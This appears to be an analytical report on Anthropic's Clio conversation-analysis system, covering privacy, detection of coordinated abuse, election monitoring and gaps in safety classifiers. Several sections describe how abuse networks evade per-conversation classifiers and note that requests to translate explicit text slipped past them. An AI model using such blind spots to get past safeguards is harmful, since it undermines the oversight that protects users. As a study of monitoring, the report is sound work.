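Anthropic answers the objection partly by citing internal controls. It restricts access to Clio, limits how long it keeps data and tries to collect only what Clio needs, such as summaries instead of full conversations. It also cites its openness in publishing Clio's design and releasing figures on how people use Claude, although competitors could benefit from them. Tamkin and colleagues add that the underlying techniques were already widely available. In the announcement, they also point out that Clio can reduce intrusion by revealing where classifiers flag innocent users.

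Anthropic's openness about Clio addresses the fear of secret monitoring, but it does less about the power the system gives the company, since users still depend on Anthropic to restrict itself. Government access is the hardest case. Internal access rules bind staff, but a court could order the company to hand over records, and results linked to accounts would help an investigator more than anonymous clusters would. In its older policy, Anthropic told users that it might disclose personal data to authorities where the law required it. The 2024 paper proposes no specific protection against such demands.

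Anthropic would store most of these conversations even without Clio, and a government could still demand them. But Clio makes them much easier to search by subject when nobody knows in advance which users to look for.

### From no geography to figures by country

Tamkin and colleagues listed as one protection against misuse that Clio "does not support analysis based on geography". Nine months later, in September 2025, Appel and colleagues published figures on Claude use in more than 150 countries and every US state.

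The figures appear to come from the same system. Axios' *Anthropic's "index" tracks AI economy* (2025) reported that Anthropic used Clio for the first edition of the Economic Index. Alex Tamkin and Miles McCain, who built Clio, also co-wrote the September edition, which relies on what it calls a privacy-preserving analysis of a million conversations.

Appel and colleagues took Free and Pro conversations from 4 to 11 August 2025 and looked up the country or state associated with each one's IP address, rather than having Claude guess users' locations from what they wrote. They excluded conversations from virtual private networks and hosting services, which can disguise a user's location. Clio could already break clusters down by other attributes, so adding location probably needed little new technology, and the 2024 limit looks more like a choice than a technical barrier.

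To protect small groups, they required at least 15 conversations and 5 accounts for each country and for each combination of country and task. Five accounts is far below the 250 they required for a cluster of user requests. The gap is partly justified, because a count for a task on a standard list reveals less than a free-text description. Their notes on method do not explain why Anthropic abandoned the earlier restriction, and Anthropic (2026) continued the country and regional breakdowns in the January edition of the index. The company had offered the restriction as reassurance, but it lasted less than a year, which weakens the other parts of the company's reply that depend on self-imposed limits.

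Location can also help with enforcement. Appel and colleagues found that Utah's use of Claude per working-age resident was almost as high as that of Washington, DC, which ranked first in the country. A notable part of Utah's activity may have been associated with coordinated abuse, even though they had excluded conversations already flagged as potential violations. They concluded that this activity did not drive their results. Someone could use the same kind of breakdown to single out users in one place for other reasons, such as their politics.

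## How did Clio find coordinated abuse?

By December 2024, Anthropic had used Clio to find three groups of accounts that were breaking its rules on a large scale. One produced search engine spam, one engaged Claude in sexual role-play, and one sold access to Claude. Tamkin and colleagues describe each group only briefly. In each case, a few Trust and Safety staff with permission to read conversations reviewed a suspicious cluster, and Anthropic closed the accounts only after further investigation.

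### Search engine spam

In the September 2024 spam case, the large cluster of keyword requests came from many free Claude.ai accounts. Keywords are phrases that website owners add to their pages so that search engines rank those pages higher.

A shared topic is weak evidence of abuse, because hundreds of unrelated marketers might want keywords for the same product. The similar structure of the accounts' prompts, which Tamkin and colleagues mention in the announcement, is a stronger clue. After investigating, staff concluded that the accounts were automated and coordinated, and Anthropic removed the whole network.

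Tamkin and colleagues do not quote the rule the network broke, but the Usage Policy's bans on spam, automated account creation and opening several accounts to avoid detection could all have applied.

### Sexual role-play

Another large cluster contained sexually explicit role-play from many accounts, all using an identical, complex prompt structure. Explicit content violates the Usage Policy even in a single conversation, so a classifier could have flagged each chat individually. But Anthropic does not usually ban people for one such violation, and a classifier that reads chats separately cannot detect links between accounts. Staff investigated and concluded that the accounts were coordinated and systematically violating the policy. Tamkin and colleagues say that Anthropic removed the accounts for coordination, not for the content.

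Whether the ban was justified therefore depends on the evidence of coordination, which Tamkin and colleagues do not describe. People share role-play prompts online, so strangers can easily use the same one. Staff may have had good reasons for ruling this out, but readers cannot assess those reasons.

It is also unclear how staff noticed the shared structure. Clio's usual summaries use at most two sentences to describe what the user wanted, so they would leave out most of a long prompt. Staff may have had Claude describe how users worded their prompts, or they may have seen the similarity only when they opened the conversations.

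### Reselling access to Claude

Tamkin and colleagues are vaguest about the reselling case. They write that Clio revealed a large amount of traffic from "several accounts" that suggested violations of "certain policies", which they do not name. Staff investigated further and found that the accounts were reselling access to Claude without authorisation, which the Usage Policy prohibits. Anthropic removed the accounts.

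Topic clusters are not an obvious way to find a reseller, because its customers may ask about anything. Anthropic's threat report *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes an account that turned out to serve more than a dozen unrelated customers, who together exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. Clio would probably scatter such an account's conversations across many clusters. In 2024, staff may have noticed the same few accounts dominating several clusters of prohibited requests, but Tamkin and colleagues do not explain what caught the staff's attention.

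### A worked example with 40 accounts

A network of accounts can be obvious in a cluster of conversations but invisible elsewhere. Suppose that in one week, 40 automated accounts each ask Claude for 25 lists of search keywords about dog beds, making 1,000 requests in total, while 30 pet-shop owners each ask for one list.

A text filter would catch the network only if its requests shared a phrase that ordinary users rarely type. A classifier that judges each conversation separately should rate all 1,030 as harmless. With a false positive rate of one in 1,000, it would flag about one of them, and closing that account would leave 39 open. Counting requests per account would not help much either, because a busy marketer might well ask for 25 lists in a week.

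Clio would put most of these requests in one cluster because Claude would summarise them in nearly the same way, however users had worded them. Staff using the enforcement version could then trace the 1,030 conversations to 70 accounts and see that 40 of those accounts had produced 97% of the conversations. Analysts can also colour Clio's map by how fast each cluster is growing, so a surge of interest in dog beds would stand out.

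Staff would not need to run Clio on every conversation. In a random 10% sample, each of the network's accounts would have a 93% chance of appearing at least once:

$$1 - 0.9^{25} \approx 0.93$$

About 37 of the 40 accounts would therefore show up, along with about 100 of their requests. However, a much smaller network might not form its own cluster.

Even a clear cluster would not prove abuse. Forty students on a marketing course, each working through the same 25 exercises, would produce the same numbers. To distinguish abuse from coursework, staff would need evidence that one operator controlled the accounts, and the requests might not provide it. Tamkin and colleagues do not say what evidence the investigators used in 2024. In one of the 2026 cases, Anthropic linked a second group of accounts to a China-based surveillance operation because the two groups shared infrastructure.

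### Why research thresholds would hide a reseller

Anthropic would probably have discarded the dog-bed cluster if it had been running Clio for research. In 2025, Appel and colleagues required at least 500 conversations and 250 accounts per cluster. The dog-bed cluster has twice the required conversations but only 70 accounts.

A research run might have dropped the reselling accounts in the same way. The 2024 minimums are unpublished, but "several accounts" was probably too few to meet them. More traffic would not have kept the cluster in the results, because even 50,000 conversations from five accounts count as only five accounts.

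A reseller can look like a few accounts with heavy traffic, so a privacy rule that hides small groups of users will tend to hide resellers too. The spam and role-play clusters came from "many" accounts, so they might still have appeared in a research run.

### What Anthropic has not disclosed

Tamkin and colleagues give no figures for any of the three cases, including how many accounts Anthropic removed and how long the accounts had been active. They also don't say whether the operators returned, which can happen quickly. After Anthropic banned the accounts behind one reseller platform in May 2026, the operator regained access within days.

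Another missing figure is the number of suspicious clusters that turned out to be innocent. If staff had investigated 30 clusters to find these three, Clio would still have been useful, but staff might also have read conversations from 27 clusters of people who had done nothing wrong. False leads therefore reduce users' privacy even when no innocent user loses an account.

Tamkin and colleagues also do not report how many of the bans were mistaken or whether anyone appealed. Appeals matter more than usual here because coordination is inferred from activity in other people's accounts. A user banned for coordination after copying a popular prompt could find nothing in their own history to explain the ban, and would struggle to contest it.

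Anthropic has some reason for secrecy, since details of an investigation could help the next spammer. Totals reveal much less, and the company has published them for other networks. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reported that three AI companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. They were training their own models on Claude's answers, a technique called distillation. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) cites early evidence that new methods had cut the data collected in such campaigns by around 90 to 99 percent. Tamkin and colleagues give no comparable estimate of how much spam or reselling Clio helped to stop.

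### What the threat reports credit to Clio

Anthropic's threat reports describe people who misused Claude and, in some cases, how the company found them. The report for March 2025, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025), contains four case studies:

- a business that ran more than 100 fake social media accounts for political clients
- a person collecting leaked passwords for security cameras
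- a recruitment scam aimed mainly at job seekers in Eastern Europe
- a novice who used Claude to develop malware

Anthropic credits Clio, hierarchical summarisation and classifiers together for its work on these cases, but does not say which tools it used in each case. Clio may have led staff to one of these people, or may only have helped them study someone they had already identified.

The fake social media accounts were on X and Facebook, and Anthropic describes a single actor using Claude to direct them. There may have been no network of Claude accounts, which is the kind of coordination Clio was built to find.

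Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025), published in August, is more specific. It covers ten cases, and Anthropic credits Clio by name with one.

| Case in the August 2025 report | How Anthropic found it |
|---|---|
| Russian-speaking malware developer | Clio |
| Data theft and extortion against at least 17 organisations | Ad hoc threat hunting |
| Chinese campaign against Vietnamese infrastructure | Ad hoc threat hunting |
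| North Koreans holding remote jobs under false identities | Public reporting, then intelligence shared by private partners |
| North Korean campaign to spread malware | Automated checks, before the accounts had sent any prompts |
| Bot that helped romance scammers | A lead from an independent researcher |
| Ransomware seller, stolen-data analyst, stolen-card shop and false-identity service | Not stated |

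The malware developer was one person, which is surprising because Tamkin and colleagues warn that Clio is not useful for finding rare behaviour such as a single example of extreme misuse. But the developer used Claude repeatedly, through Claude.ai, the API and Claude Code. With the account threshold lifted, one person's many similar conversations could form a cluster. Anthropic does not say whether this happened.

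Samples of the malware appeared on VirusTotal, a site where people upload suspicious files for scanning, within two hours of Claude writing the code. So at least some of the malware had probably spread before Anthropic acted. The case study does not mention what Anthropic did about the developer's accounts, and it gives no file identifiers outsiders could use to look up the samples.

The September 2026 report covers operations that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It credits none of them to Clio but names other sources for some. A tip from the investigative project All Eyes on Wagner led Anthropic to a Russian propaganda operation in the Central African Republic, and a tip from OpenAI led it to a campaign of fake grassroots posts in Kenya. Research on making a virus more transmissible came to Anthropic's attention when a classifier blocked a request for help with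 the grant application.

For many other cases, Anthropic mentions only "internal detections" or "internal investigations", which could include Clio. In one of these, a person in Bangladesh used 29 Claude accounts to write fake political news. A program requested it in identical batches of 15 headlines, three stories and 15 image prompts. Clio should be good at grouping such repetitive requests, but Anthropic does not say whether staff used it in this case.

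Anthropic is clearer about how it now looks for resellers and distillation campaigns. It examines metadata and signs of irregular activity to find the networks of accounts that supply them. It then tries to identify the organisation responsible, so it can act against the whole network instead of one account at a time. SecurityBrief Asia reported that Anthropic had also built classifiers and "behavioural fingerprinting" systems, which look for patterns including coordinated activity across many accounts. By 2026, Anthropic had other ways to find coordinated abuse, including the reselling it had once found with Clio.

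The small number of published cases that credit Clio is weak evidence about how often staff use it. In 2026 Anthropic described its published cases as the most notable and novel ones, not as typical misuse. In its March 2025 report, published that April, Anthropic said its threat intelligence programme exists partly to catch harms that its standard detection misses. Anthropic would therefore be unlikely to include an ordinary spam network in these reports, even if staff were using Clio to find one every week.

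## What did Clio find around elections and a new product launch?

The accounts in all three cases of coordinated abuse were breaking rules that Anthropic had already written. Anthropic has also used Clio to look for harms its staff had not thought of, which Tamkin and colleagues call "unknown unknowns". They consider Clio especially useful for this when circumstances are changing, such as when a new feature alters what Claude can do or an election affects what people want from it.

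To look for such harms, staff choose a feature or subject, run Clio on conversations that involve it, and read the cluster titles for anything unexpected.

### The launch of computer use

In October 2024 Anthropic released an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet that could operate a desktop computer. Staff had tested the feature and prepared for misuse by spammers, but they accepted that they could not foresee every risk. After the launch, they used Claude to identify conversations where it had operated a computer, then ran Clio on a large sample of them.

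Suppose thousands of people started using Claude to fill in job applications, each sending hundreds a week. Every application might be honest, so testing whether Claude obeys harmful instructions would not reveal a problem. But a large Clio cluster titled "Complete job applications on recruitment websites" might prompt someone to ask how employers were coping with the volume.

The Trust and Safety team used the real results to refine Anthropic's safety measures, better understand the harms of computer use and act against accounts that broke the rules. In the announcement, written only about two months after the launch, Tamkin and colleagues add that Clio's insights helped to improve safety measures throughout the rollout and in future versions of Anthropic's systems.

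Tamkin and colleagues do not name a cluster, a harm or a safety measure that changed, so the accounts may have been doing something nobody had foreseen or sending the spam that staff had predicted. The paper at least describes what the accounts in the search engine spam network asked for, but here readers have only Anthropic's word that the monitoring was useful.

The source of the conversations may explain the lack of detail. In a footnote to this example, Tamkin and colleagues say that Anthropic includes API traffic in safety investigations but that they share no results from it. If many of the computer-use conversations came from developers using the API, the team would have had to leave the findings out.

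### The 2024 US elections

Tamkin and colleagues report that, ahead of the elections, staff feared people would use Claude to mass-produce misleading content, aim disinformation at particular groups, or impersonate candidates and election officials. They also wanted to catch misuse they hadn't anticipated. In the months before the vote, they had Claude pick out conversations related to US politics, voting or democratic participation, and the Trust and Safety team reviewed the resulting clusters.

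Many of the clusters were harmless. In one, people wanted to understand how the US political system works, and another was titled "Assist with academic data analysis and research". That title does not mention politics, and the cluster was probably included because staff had worded the screening question loosely.

Other clusters looked suspicious enough for a closer review. Staff often ran Clio again, read a limited number of conversations, and removed accounts where they found violations. Tamkin and colleagues do not explain what the additional runs covered. Running Clio on a single suspicious cluster could split it into smaller groups, perhaps separating students comparing campaign speeches from people who wanted Claude to write one. Staff would then not need to read the students' conversations.

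Most of the election-related activity that Anthropic removed was ordinary campaigning, such as producing campaign material, which the Usage Policy prohibited at the time. A volunteer who asked for a leaflet promoting a council candidate would have broken the rule even if the leaflet was entirely true.

Anthropic had banned campaigning before the election, so this was already a known risk. Tamkin and colleagues describe no election harm that the existing rules failed to cover. That is mildly reassuring, because a large and unexpected form of abuse on Claude.ai would probably have produced a visible cluster. Small operations might not have, and the team warns that Clio cannot prove a behaviour is absent.

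### Anthropic's figures for 2024

*Elections and AI in 2024* (2024), published by Anthropic the same day as the Clio paper, puts election-related activity at less than 0.5% of all use that year. The share rose to just over 1% in the weeks before the US vote. These figures cover the API as well as Claude.ai.

Anthropic also used Clio to study what people used Claude for during election week, 2–8 November. About two-thirds of the election-related conversations asked Claude to explain or analyse politics, including policies, current events and voting patterns. Less often, people asked it to translate election information or write educational material about democracy. A small proportion broke the Usage Policy, mainly through campaigning.

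Over the year, Anthropic took about 100 election-related enforcement actions worldwide, including warnings and some bans for repeat violators. The company does not say how many began with a Clio cluster. India, South Africa, Mexico, the United Kingdom, France and the European Union also held elections that year, so the number related to the US vote could be well below 100.

Anthropic gives two reasons for thinking the risk of election abuse was low. Claude produced only text, so nobody could use it to make deepfake videos. It also talked to people one at a time, whereas a social media platform can spread a post to millions. The second reason is weaker, because users can paste Claude's text anywhere. Months later, Anthropic reported that a business had used Claude to run more than 100 fake social media accounts for political clients.

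France's snap election in the summer of 2024 caught Anthropic unprepared. Claude's training data ended in April, so Claude could not give accurate information about the new election dates. Anthropic responded by explaining Claude's knowledge cutoff more clearly in the system prompt and in a banner shown to users.

Anthropic does not credit Clio with finding this problem, and Clio could easily have missed it. When grouping conversations by what users ask for, Clio would put questions about French election dates under the same title whether or not Claude answered them correctly. To find the error, staff would have had to use Clio to ask about Claude's answers, and they would probably have needed some reason to suspect that the answers were out of date.

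### Measuring political use before the 2026 midterms

Two years later, Anthropic used Clio to estimate how common different political uses were. *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms*, published on 14 October 2026, presents an analysis of 250,000 conversations from a single week. The first three percentages below are shares of US conversations on Claude.ai, and the fourth appears to be as well, so their sample sizes depend on how many of the 250,000 came from the United States.

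| Type of conversation | Share | Number if all 250,000 were from the US | Number if 50,000 were from the US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politics, public policy or social issues | 5.75% | 14,375 | 2,875 |
| Elections or voting | 0.51% | 1,275 | 255 |
| Asking whom or what to vote for | 0.01% | 25 | 5 |
| Breaking Anthropic's election rules | 0.002% | 5 | 1 |

The political category includes following the news, researching public policy and navigating government services. People asked Claude where candidates stood on an issue more often than they asked whom to support.

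The two smallest percentages are low partly because most conversations have nothing to do with elections. Among election conversations, about one in 50 asked for a voting recommendation and about one in 255 broke the rules. Neither ratio can be compared directly with 2024, because Anthropic published no equivalent rate for that year and has since relaxed its campaigning rules.

Free Systems' *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude*, an outside analysis of data from Anthropic's Economic Index, found that people get information from Claude rather than recommendations. This supports Anthropic's interpretation, but it is not an independent check because the data also came from Anthropic.

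### What a count of five can support

If all 250,000 conversations were a random sample of US traffic, 0.002% would be five conversations. A count that small varies a good deal by chance, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.6 to 11.7 conversations, or 0.0006% to 0.005%. Even at the upper end, only about one conversation in 21,000 would have broken the rules, so five cases are enough to conclude that violations of the kind Anthropic counted were rare that week.

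Five violations are too few to show a trend. If a second sample of the same size contained ten, a gap at least that large would still occur about 30% of the time when the true rate had not changed. The second count would have to reach about 15 before chance became an unlikely explanation. This calculation also assumes that the conversations are independent, but one persistent user could have been responsible for all five violations.

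A small share of conversations can still cause a lot of harm. One person can use a single conversation to write a false story that thousands of people read. A coordinated network might add nothing to the count if each of its requests was acceptable on its own, as in the search engine spam case.

The figures also leave out some of the people most likely to cause trouble. They cover Claude.ai but not the API, which would suit someone generating propaganda automatically. If the last figure covers only US conversations, it also excludes most foreign operators trying to influence American voters, and would have missed the person in Bangladesh who used 29 accounts to write fake political news. The 0.002% is best read as the rate of detectable violations among American consumers, which doesn't capture the whole threat to the election.

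### How Anthropic could have counted them

Clio's usual clusters would be a poor measure of something this rare, because their sizes depend partly on chance differences in Claude's wording. To measure how common something is, Anthropic advises researchers to have Claude sort each conversation into fixed categories and count the results. For example, Claude could answer "Does the user ask whom or what to vote for?" about each one.

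Five conversations would also be too few to appear in the results of a research run, since even the 2025 country figures required at least 15. Anthropic may have removed the minimums, as it does for enforcement. It could also have calculated the number by subtracting the published categories from the total.

Staff may instead have selected the 250,000 conversations for political content, rather than at random from all traffic, and then converted the results into shares of all US use. In that case, 0.002% would represent about 87 conversations, and the estimate would be much firmer, with a margin of error of roughly 20% in either direction.

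Whichever method Anthropic used, Claude's labelling mistakes could affect the result more than chance. If Claude mislabelled one in 10,000 harmless conversations as a violation, a sample of 250,000 would produce about 25 false alarms, five times the reported number. Anthropic's published accuracy tests do not establish an error rate for this task, which requires Claude to apply a policy as well as recognise a topic.

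There would be fewer false alarms if Claude first selected the 14,375 political conversations and then checked only those for violations. At the same error rate, this would produce one or two false alarms, which authorised staff could find and remove by reading the few flagged conversations. Staff could not read the other 249,995 conversations to look for violations that Claude had missed, so the final count would be closer to a minimum than an estimate.

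Anthropic could also learn more by concentrating on election conversations. At the October rate, a sample of 50,000 of them would contain about 200 violations, enough to tell whether the rate had doubled from one month to the next and which kinds of violation were most common.

### Election Day 2026

People talked to Claude about the election far more on Election Day than the October sample had indicated. According to Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026), about 10% of US conversations on Claude.ai that day touched on politics, and more than 5% concerned elections or voting. The share concerning elections or voting was about ten times as high as in October. If the same fraction of election conversations had broken the rules as in October, violations would have risen to about 0.02% of all US conversations. Anthropic concluded that misuse "remained rare".

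Most people still wanted information, such as how to register or where a candidate stood. But in judicial races, ballot measures and other contests that get little attention, people asked far more often for help comparing the choices or picking one. This was hard to see from the low overall rate in October.

Asking Claude which judge to vote for breaks no rule, so a count of violations would not include it, but it makes the quality of Claude's answers more important. *An update on our election safeguards* (April 2026) states Anthropic's aim of giving people accurate and balanced responses on political topics. If thousands of voters in one county asked about the same little-known candidates, slanted answers could affect the result more than a handful of prohibited campaign leaflets.

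## What did Clio show about classifier errors and needless refusals?

Anthropic also used Clio to check its own safeguards. Tamkin and colleagues took half a million conversations and compared whether the safety classifiers had flagged each one with how worrying Claude rated it. If the classifiers' flags and Claude's ratings didn't match across a whole cluster, at least one of them was probably wrong about that kind of conversation.

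Tamkin and colleagues drew the conversations from the Free and Pro versions of Claude.ai between 31 October and 13 November 2024. That period included the US elections, so political conversations were probably more common than usual.

### The concern score

Claude rated each conversation by answering the question of how "concerning or potentially harmful" it was from a safety perspective. The prompt defined five levels:

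| Score | Meaning | Example in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Not concerning at all | A friendly chat about favourite books |
| 2 | Slightly concerning, but likely harmless | A heated but civil debate about politics |
| 3 | Moderately concerning, may warrant a closer look | A controversial topic that could escalate |
| 4 | Very concerning, likely needs review | Possible self-harm |
| 5 | Extremely concerning, needs immediate review | Explicit threats of violence, or illegal activities |

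The paper is inconsistent about which model did the rating. The main text names Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but according to the appendix, the smaller Claude 3 Haiku extracted the facets, including this one. Tamkin and colleagues also don't say which model's scores they checked against human ratings, so the check may not apply to the model that rated the half-million conversations.

For each cluster, Anthropic calculated the average concern score and the share of conversations that the classifiers had flagged. Clusters with higher concern scores tended to have a larger share flagged, with a Pearson correlation of 0.71. The square of 0.71 is about 0.5, so concern scores account for roughly half of the variation in flag rates between clusters.

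The other half includes the classifiers' mistakes. Possible false negatives are cases where Claude's concern scores were high but the classifiers' flag rates were low, and possible false positives are cases where flag rates were high but concern scores were low.

To make the published chart easier to read, Tamkin and colleagues left out clusters with an average concern score below 1.75. This removes the clusters Claude considered most harmless, including any that the classifiers flagged heavily. To find false positives, they also ran Clio on flagged conversations alone and looked for clusters with low concern scores. This makes mistaken flags easier to see. Fifty wrongly flagged recipes might go unnoticed among thousands of ordinary cooking conversations, but they could form their own cluster when Clio groups only flagged conversations.

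### A worked example with two clusters

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose that clusters with an average concern of about 1.1 usually have a flag rate of 0.5%, and that clusters with an average of about 3.9 usually have a flag rate of 60%. An analyst notices two clusters that don't fit:

| Hypothetical cluster | Conversations | Average concern | Flagged | Flags expected at that level of concern |
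|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improve cover letters for nursing jobs | 1,000 | 1.1 | 120 (12%) | 5 |
| Translate erotic stories into other languages | 400 | 3.9 | 32 (8%) | 240 |

The first cluster has 115 more flags than expected. Nothing about a nurse's cover letter suggests harm, so the analyst suspects false positives. Authorised staff could read some of the flagged letters and might find that most contain a home address. The classifier's developers could then add harmless letters with addresses to its training examples.

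In the second cluster, 208 flags are missing. Staff could read some of the 368 unflagged conversations to check whether they contain explicit text. If they do, the developers need examples in which the user asks for a translation instead of a new story.

Neither gap could plausibly be due to chance, but smaller ones could. A sample of 500,000 conversations, grouped 100 to a cluster, would produce 5,000 clusters. Even if the classifiers flagged exactly 1% of conversations on every topic, about 17 of those clusters would contain five or more flags by chance. Staff would need to see a small gap again in a second sample before asking anyone to retrain a classifier.

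### Harmless conversations that the classifiers flagged

The classifiers flagged too many requests for help with résumés and job applications, and too many conversations about choosing profile pictures and headshots. Tamkin and colleagues don't explain the errors with photos, but a request to assess photos of a person might look like an attempt to identify or track someone.

Several clusters of programming questions had the same problem, especially those close to security or networking. In the announcement, Tamkin and colleagues also mention web scraping (automatically collecting data from websites) and say the classifiers occasionally mistook such questions for hacking attempts. This error is harder to fix than the others because someone securing a home network and someone breaking into one may ask about the same ports and passwords, and a classifier that ignored such questions would miss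 real attacks.

The oddest false positives were conversations about Dungeons & Dragons, a fantasy role-playing game in which players track each creature's strength in combat. Tamkin and colleagues illustrate this with made-up notes on a paladin with a flaming sword, which list the damage from each attack and an ability that gives him an advantage against a chosen target. Out of context, these references to weapons, injuries and targets could be mistaken for real violence.

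Each conversation resembles a prohibited one in its wording or contents but has an innocent purpose. Readers can see that these topics are harmless without relying on Claude's rating, so the examples are convincing even if the rating is imperfect.

It is much less clear how often the errors occurred, because Tamkin and colleagues give no flag rate for any of the harmless topics. Their paper says the classifiers "often" flagged résumés and Dungeons & Dragons statistics by mistake, while their announcement, published the same day, says "sometimes". The rate matters because an error that affects 2% of job seekers would call for a very different response from one that affects 40%.

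Even a low error rate can produce many false alarms, because harmless conversations far outnumber harmful ones. Suppose 1% of the 500,000 conversations were harmful, and the classifiers caught 90% of those but also flagged 1% of the harmless ones. They would flag 4,500 harmful conversations and 4,950 harmless ones, so more than half of the flags would be wrong.

A mistaken flag can reduce a user's privacy even if the user never learns of it. Authorised staff may read flagged conversations, and a résumé contains the name, address and work history that Clio's privacy protections are meant to keep from human readers. Anthropic's older privacy policy also allowed training on flagged conversations, so a classifier's mistake could have made a job seeker's résumé eligible for training. Fewer false positives would improve privacy and reduce wasted work for reviewers.

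### Harmful conversations that the classifiers missed

The false negatives that Tamkin and colleagues report all involve sexual content, violence or sensitive role-play. The researchers don't explain why the classifiers so often missed translations of explicit text, but a classifier trained mainly on requests to write such text might miss requests to translate it.

The classifiers flagged 60% of the conversations in another cluster, titled "write an uncensored novel with extreme sexual and violent content", and 31% of those in one titled "engage in unconstrained fictional roleplay with sensitive themes".

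Tamkin and colleagues don't report how many conversations in either cluster were actual violations, so the share of violations that the classifiers missed is unknown. If every conversation broke the rules, the classifiers missed 40% of the violations in the first cluster and 69% in the second. But a cluster's title can make it sound worse than its typical conversation, and a role-play about bereavement has a sensitive theme without violating anything. If only half of the role-play conversations broke the rules and all the flags fell on that half, the classifiers missed 38% of the violations in that cluster.

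The role-play result also depends on where Clio drew the line between clusters. On the chart, Tamkin and colleagues point to a second cluster, of "ethically unconstrained" role-play, as one where Claude and the classifiers agreed that the conversations should be flagged. Its description is almost the same as the first cluster's. The classifiers may have recognised one style of role-play well and another poorly, or the second cluster may have contained more explicit material.

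Field reports that the team found explicit pornographic stories and a network of spam bots that the classifiers "hadn't picked up". Going by the published figures, that is too strong for the stories, because the classifiers caught more than half of the conversations in the uncensored-novel cluster. Miles McCain told her he was surprised that the team could be so open about where Anthropic's systems were "falling short". The disclosure was unusual because it named specific weaknesses, including one that a user could exploit by asking for a translation.

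Claude may have refused some of the requests that the classifiers missed, and Tamkin and colleagues note that they left Anthropic's other classifiers out of the comparison. In the hypothetical translation cluster, if Claude refused 300 of the 368 requests that the classifier missed, it provided at most 68 translations, and another classifier might have caught some of those.

The concern score doesn't show whether Claude answered the requests that the classifiers missed, because it covers the whole conversation, including the request. A conversation in which a user asks how to make a weapon can score high even if Claude refuses. Clio can show the share of refusals in each cluster, so Anthropic could have reported how often Claude answered the missed requests. The paper doesn't include this figure, although it matters most for safety.

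### Can Claude's rating serve as the truth?

For the comparison, Tamkin and colleagues treated the concern score as the correct answer and counted classifier results that disagreed with it as possible errors. They justified this with a test on 200 conversations, in which Claude's scores and human ratings had a Spearman correlation of 0.84. Spearman correlation compares rankings, so a high value means that the conversations people rated most concerning were mostly the ones Claude scored highest.

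If Claude rated every conversation one point higher than people did, the correlation would still be perfect. Tamkin and colleagues chose correlation because they use the scores only to compare conversations with each other, and a uniform shift wouldn't affect those comparisons. But a shift confined to one subject would distort them: if Claude scored all romantic fiction a point too high, romance clusters would move towards the top left of the chart and look like false negatives.

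With 200 conversations, sampling error alone leaves a range of about 0.79 to 0.88 around the result. The choice of conversations is a bigger problem, because Anthropic's safety tools had already flagged half of them. The flagged half helps show whether Claude can tell a justified flag from a mistaken one. But harmful conversations that the tools had missed could appear only in the other half, a random sample of 100. If 1% of ordinary conversations are harmful, that sample would include about one. The test therefore provides reasonable support for using the score to find false positives, but almost none for finding false negatives.

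Tamkin and colleagues also don't report how well the human raters agreed with each other. People often disagree about whether a violent story is worrying, so without that figure it is hard to know whether 0.84 is close to the best possible result.

The score and the classifiers also measure different things. The classifiers look for breaches of the Usage Policy, but the question Claude answered doesn't mention the policy. Someone who confides suicidal thoughts breaks no rule, yet the prompt gives possible self-harm as an example of a 4. A cluster of such conversations with few flags would look like a false negative even if the classifiers were working as intended. In 2024, a polite campaign leaflet broke the rules but might well have earned a 1 from Claude, in which case a correct flag would have looked like a false positive.

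Claude may give concern scores that are too high. In its August 2026 advice to outside researchers, Anthropic warns that Claude tends to name a problem when asked to describe harms, even if the problem is minor. This is worst when the question gives Claude no way to answer that nothing is wrong. The concern scale allows that answer, as a score of 1. Anthropic also suggests using a separate classifier to select flagged conversations before clustering them, which is how Tamkin and colleagues looked for false positives. If Claude still scored too high, some conversations would be wrongly counted as false negatives, and some real false positives would be missed.

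### Mistakes that the rater and the classifiers share

The comparison can only reveal mistakes on which Claude and the classifiers disagree. If both rate a new kind of scam as harmless, its cluster will have a low concern score and a low flag rate, as a harmless cluster would. By 2025 Anthropic was building its classifiers from Claude models. If it was already doing so in 2024, Claude and the classifiers came from the same model family and were probably trained on much of the same data.

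Research on other tasks suggests that AI models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% by guessing. In a second set of 349 models, the overlap was greater between models from the same company or with the same basic architecture. More accurate models also shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies.

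Kim and colleagues then used one model's answers to grade the others, much as Tamkin and colleagues used Claude's ratings to grade the classifiers. This method overstated the accuracy of models weaker than the grading model, because mistakes they shared with it counted as correct. The overstatement was often larger for models from the same company as the grading model. The method also understated the accuracy of stronger models, because their correct answers counted as wrong whenever the grading model was mistaken. Anthropic's classifiers may therefore have missed more than the comparison showed, and some of their apparent errors may have been Claude's.

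Newer models still tend to be wrong on the same cases. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) compared AI judges' choices between two responses with trusted answers. Three leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were each right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. They were wrong together 7.7 times as often as they would have been if their errors were independent.

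A simple calculation shows how much this could matter for Clio. Suppose the classifiers and the rater each miss 10% of harmful conversations. If $p$ is the share that each one misses and $\rho$ is the correlation between their errors, the share that both miss is:

$$P(\text{both miss}) = p^2 + \rho\,p(1-p)$$

If the errors are independent ($\rho = 0$), 1% of harmful conversations get past both the classifiers and Claude's rating. Out of 1,000 harmful conversations, the classifiers would miss 100, and Claude's rating would catch 90 of those. With a correlation of 0.56, about 6% would get past both, so Claude's rating would catch only about 40 of the 100 and miss about 60.

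The correlation between Claude's ratings and Anthropic's classifiers is unknown. Neither study tested safety classifiers, and judging which of two answers is better is a different task from spotting a violation. Still, Tamkin and colleagues' method works best when Claude's errors are independent of the classifiers' errors, and their paper presents no evidence of that independence.

Using another company's leading model as the rater might not help much. Hossain and colleagues found that leading models' errors were almost equally correlated whether the models came from different companies or the same one. Their errors were much less correlated with those of smaller models whose weights are public, averaging only 0.07. Anthropic could run such a model on its own computers, without sending users' conversations to a competitor. But the smaller models were right only about two-thirds of the time,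 so staff would have many more false leads to check.

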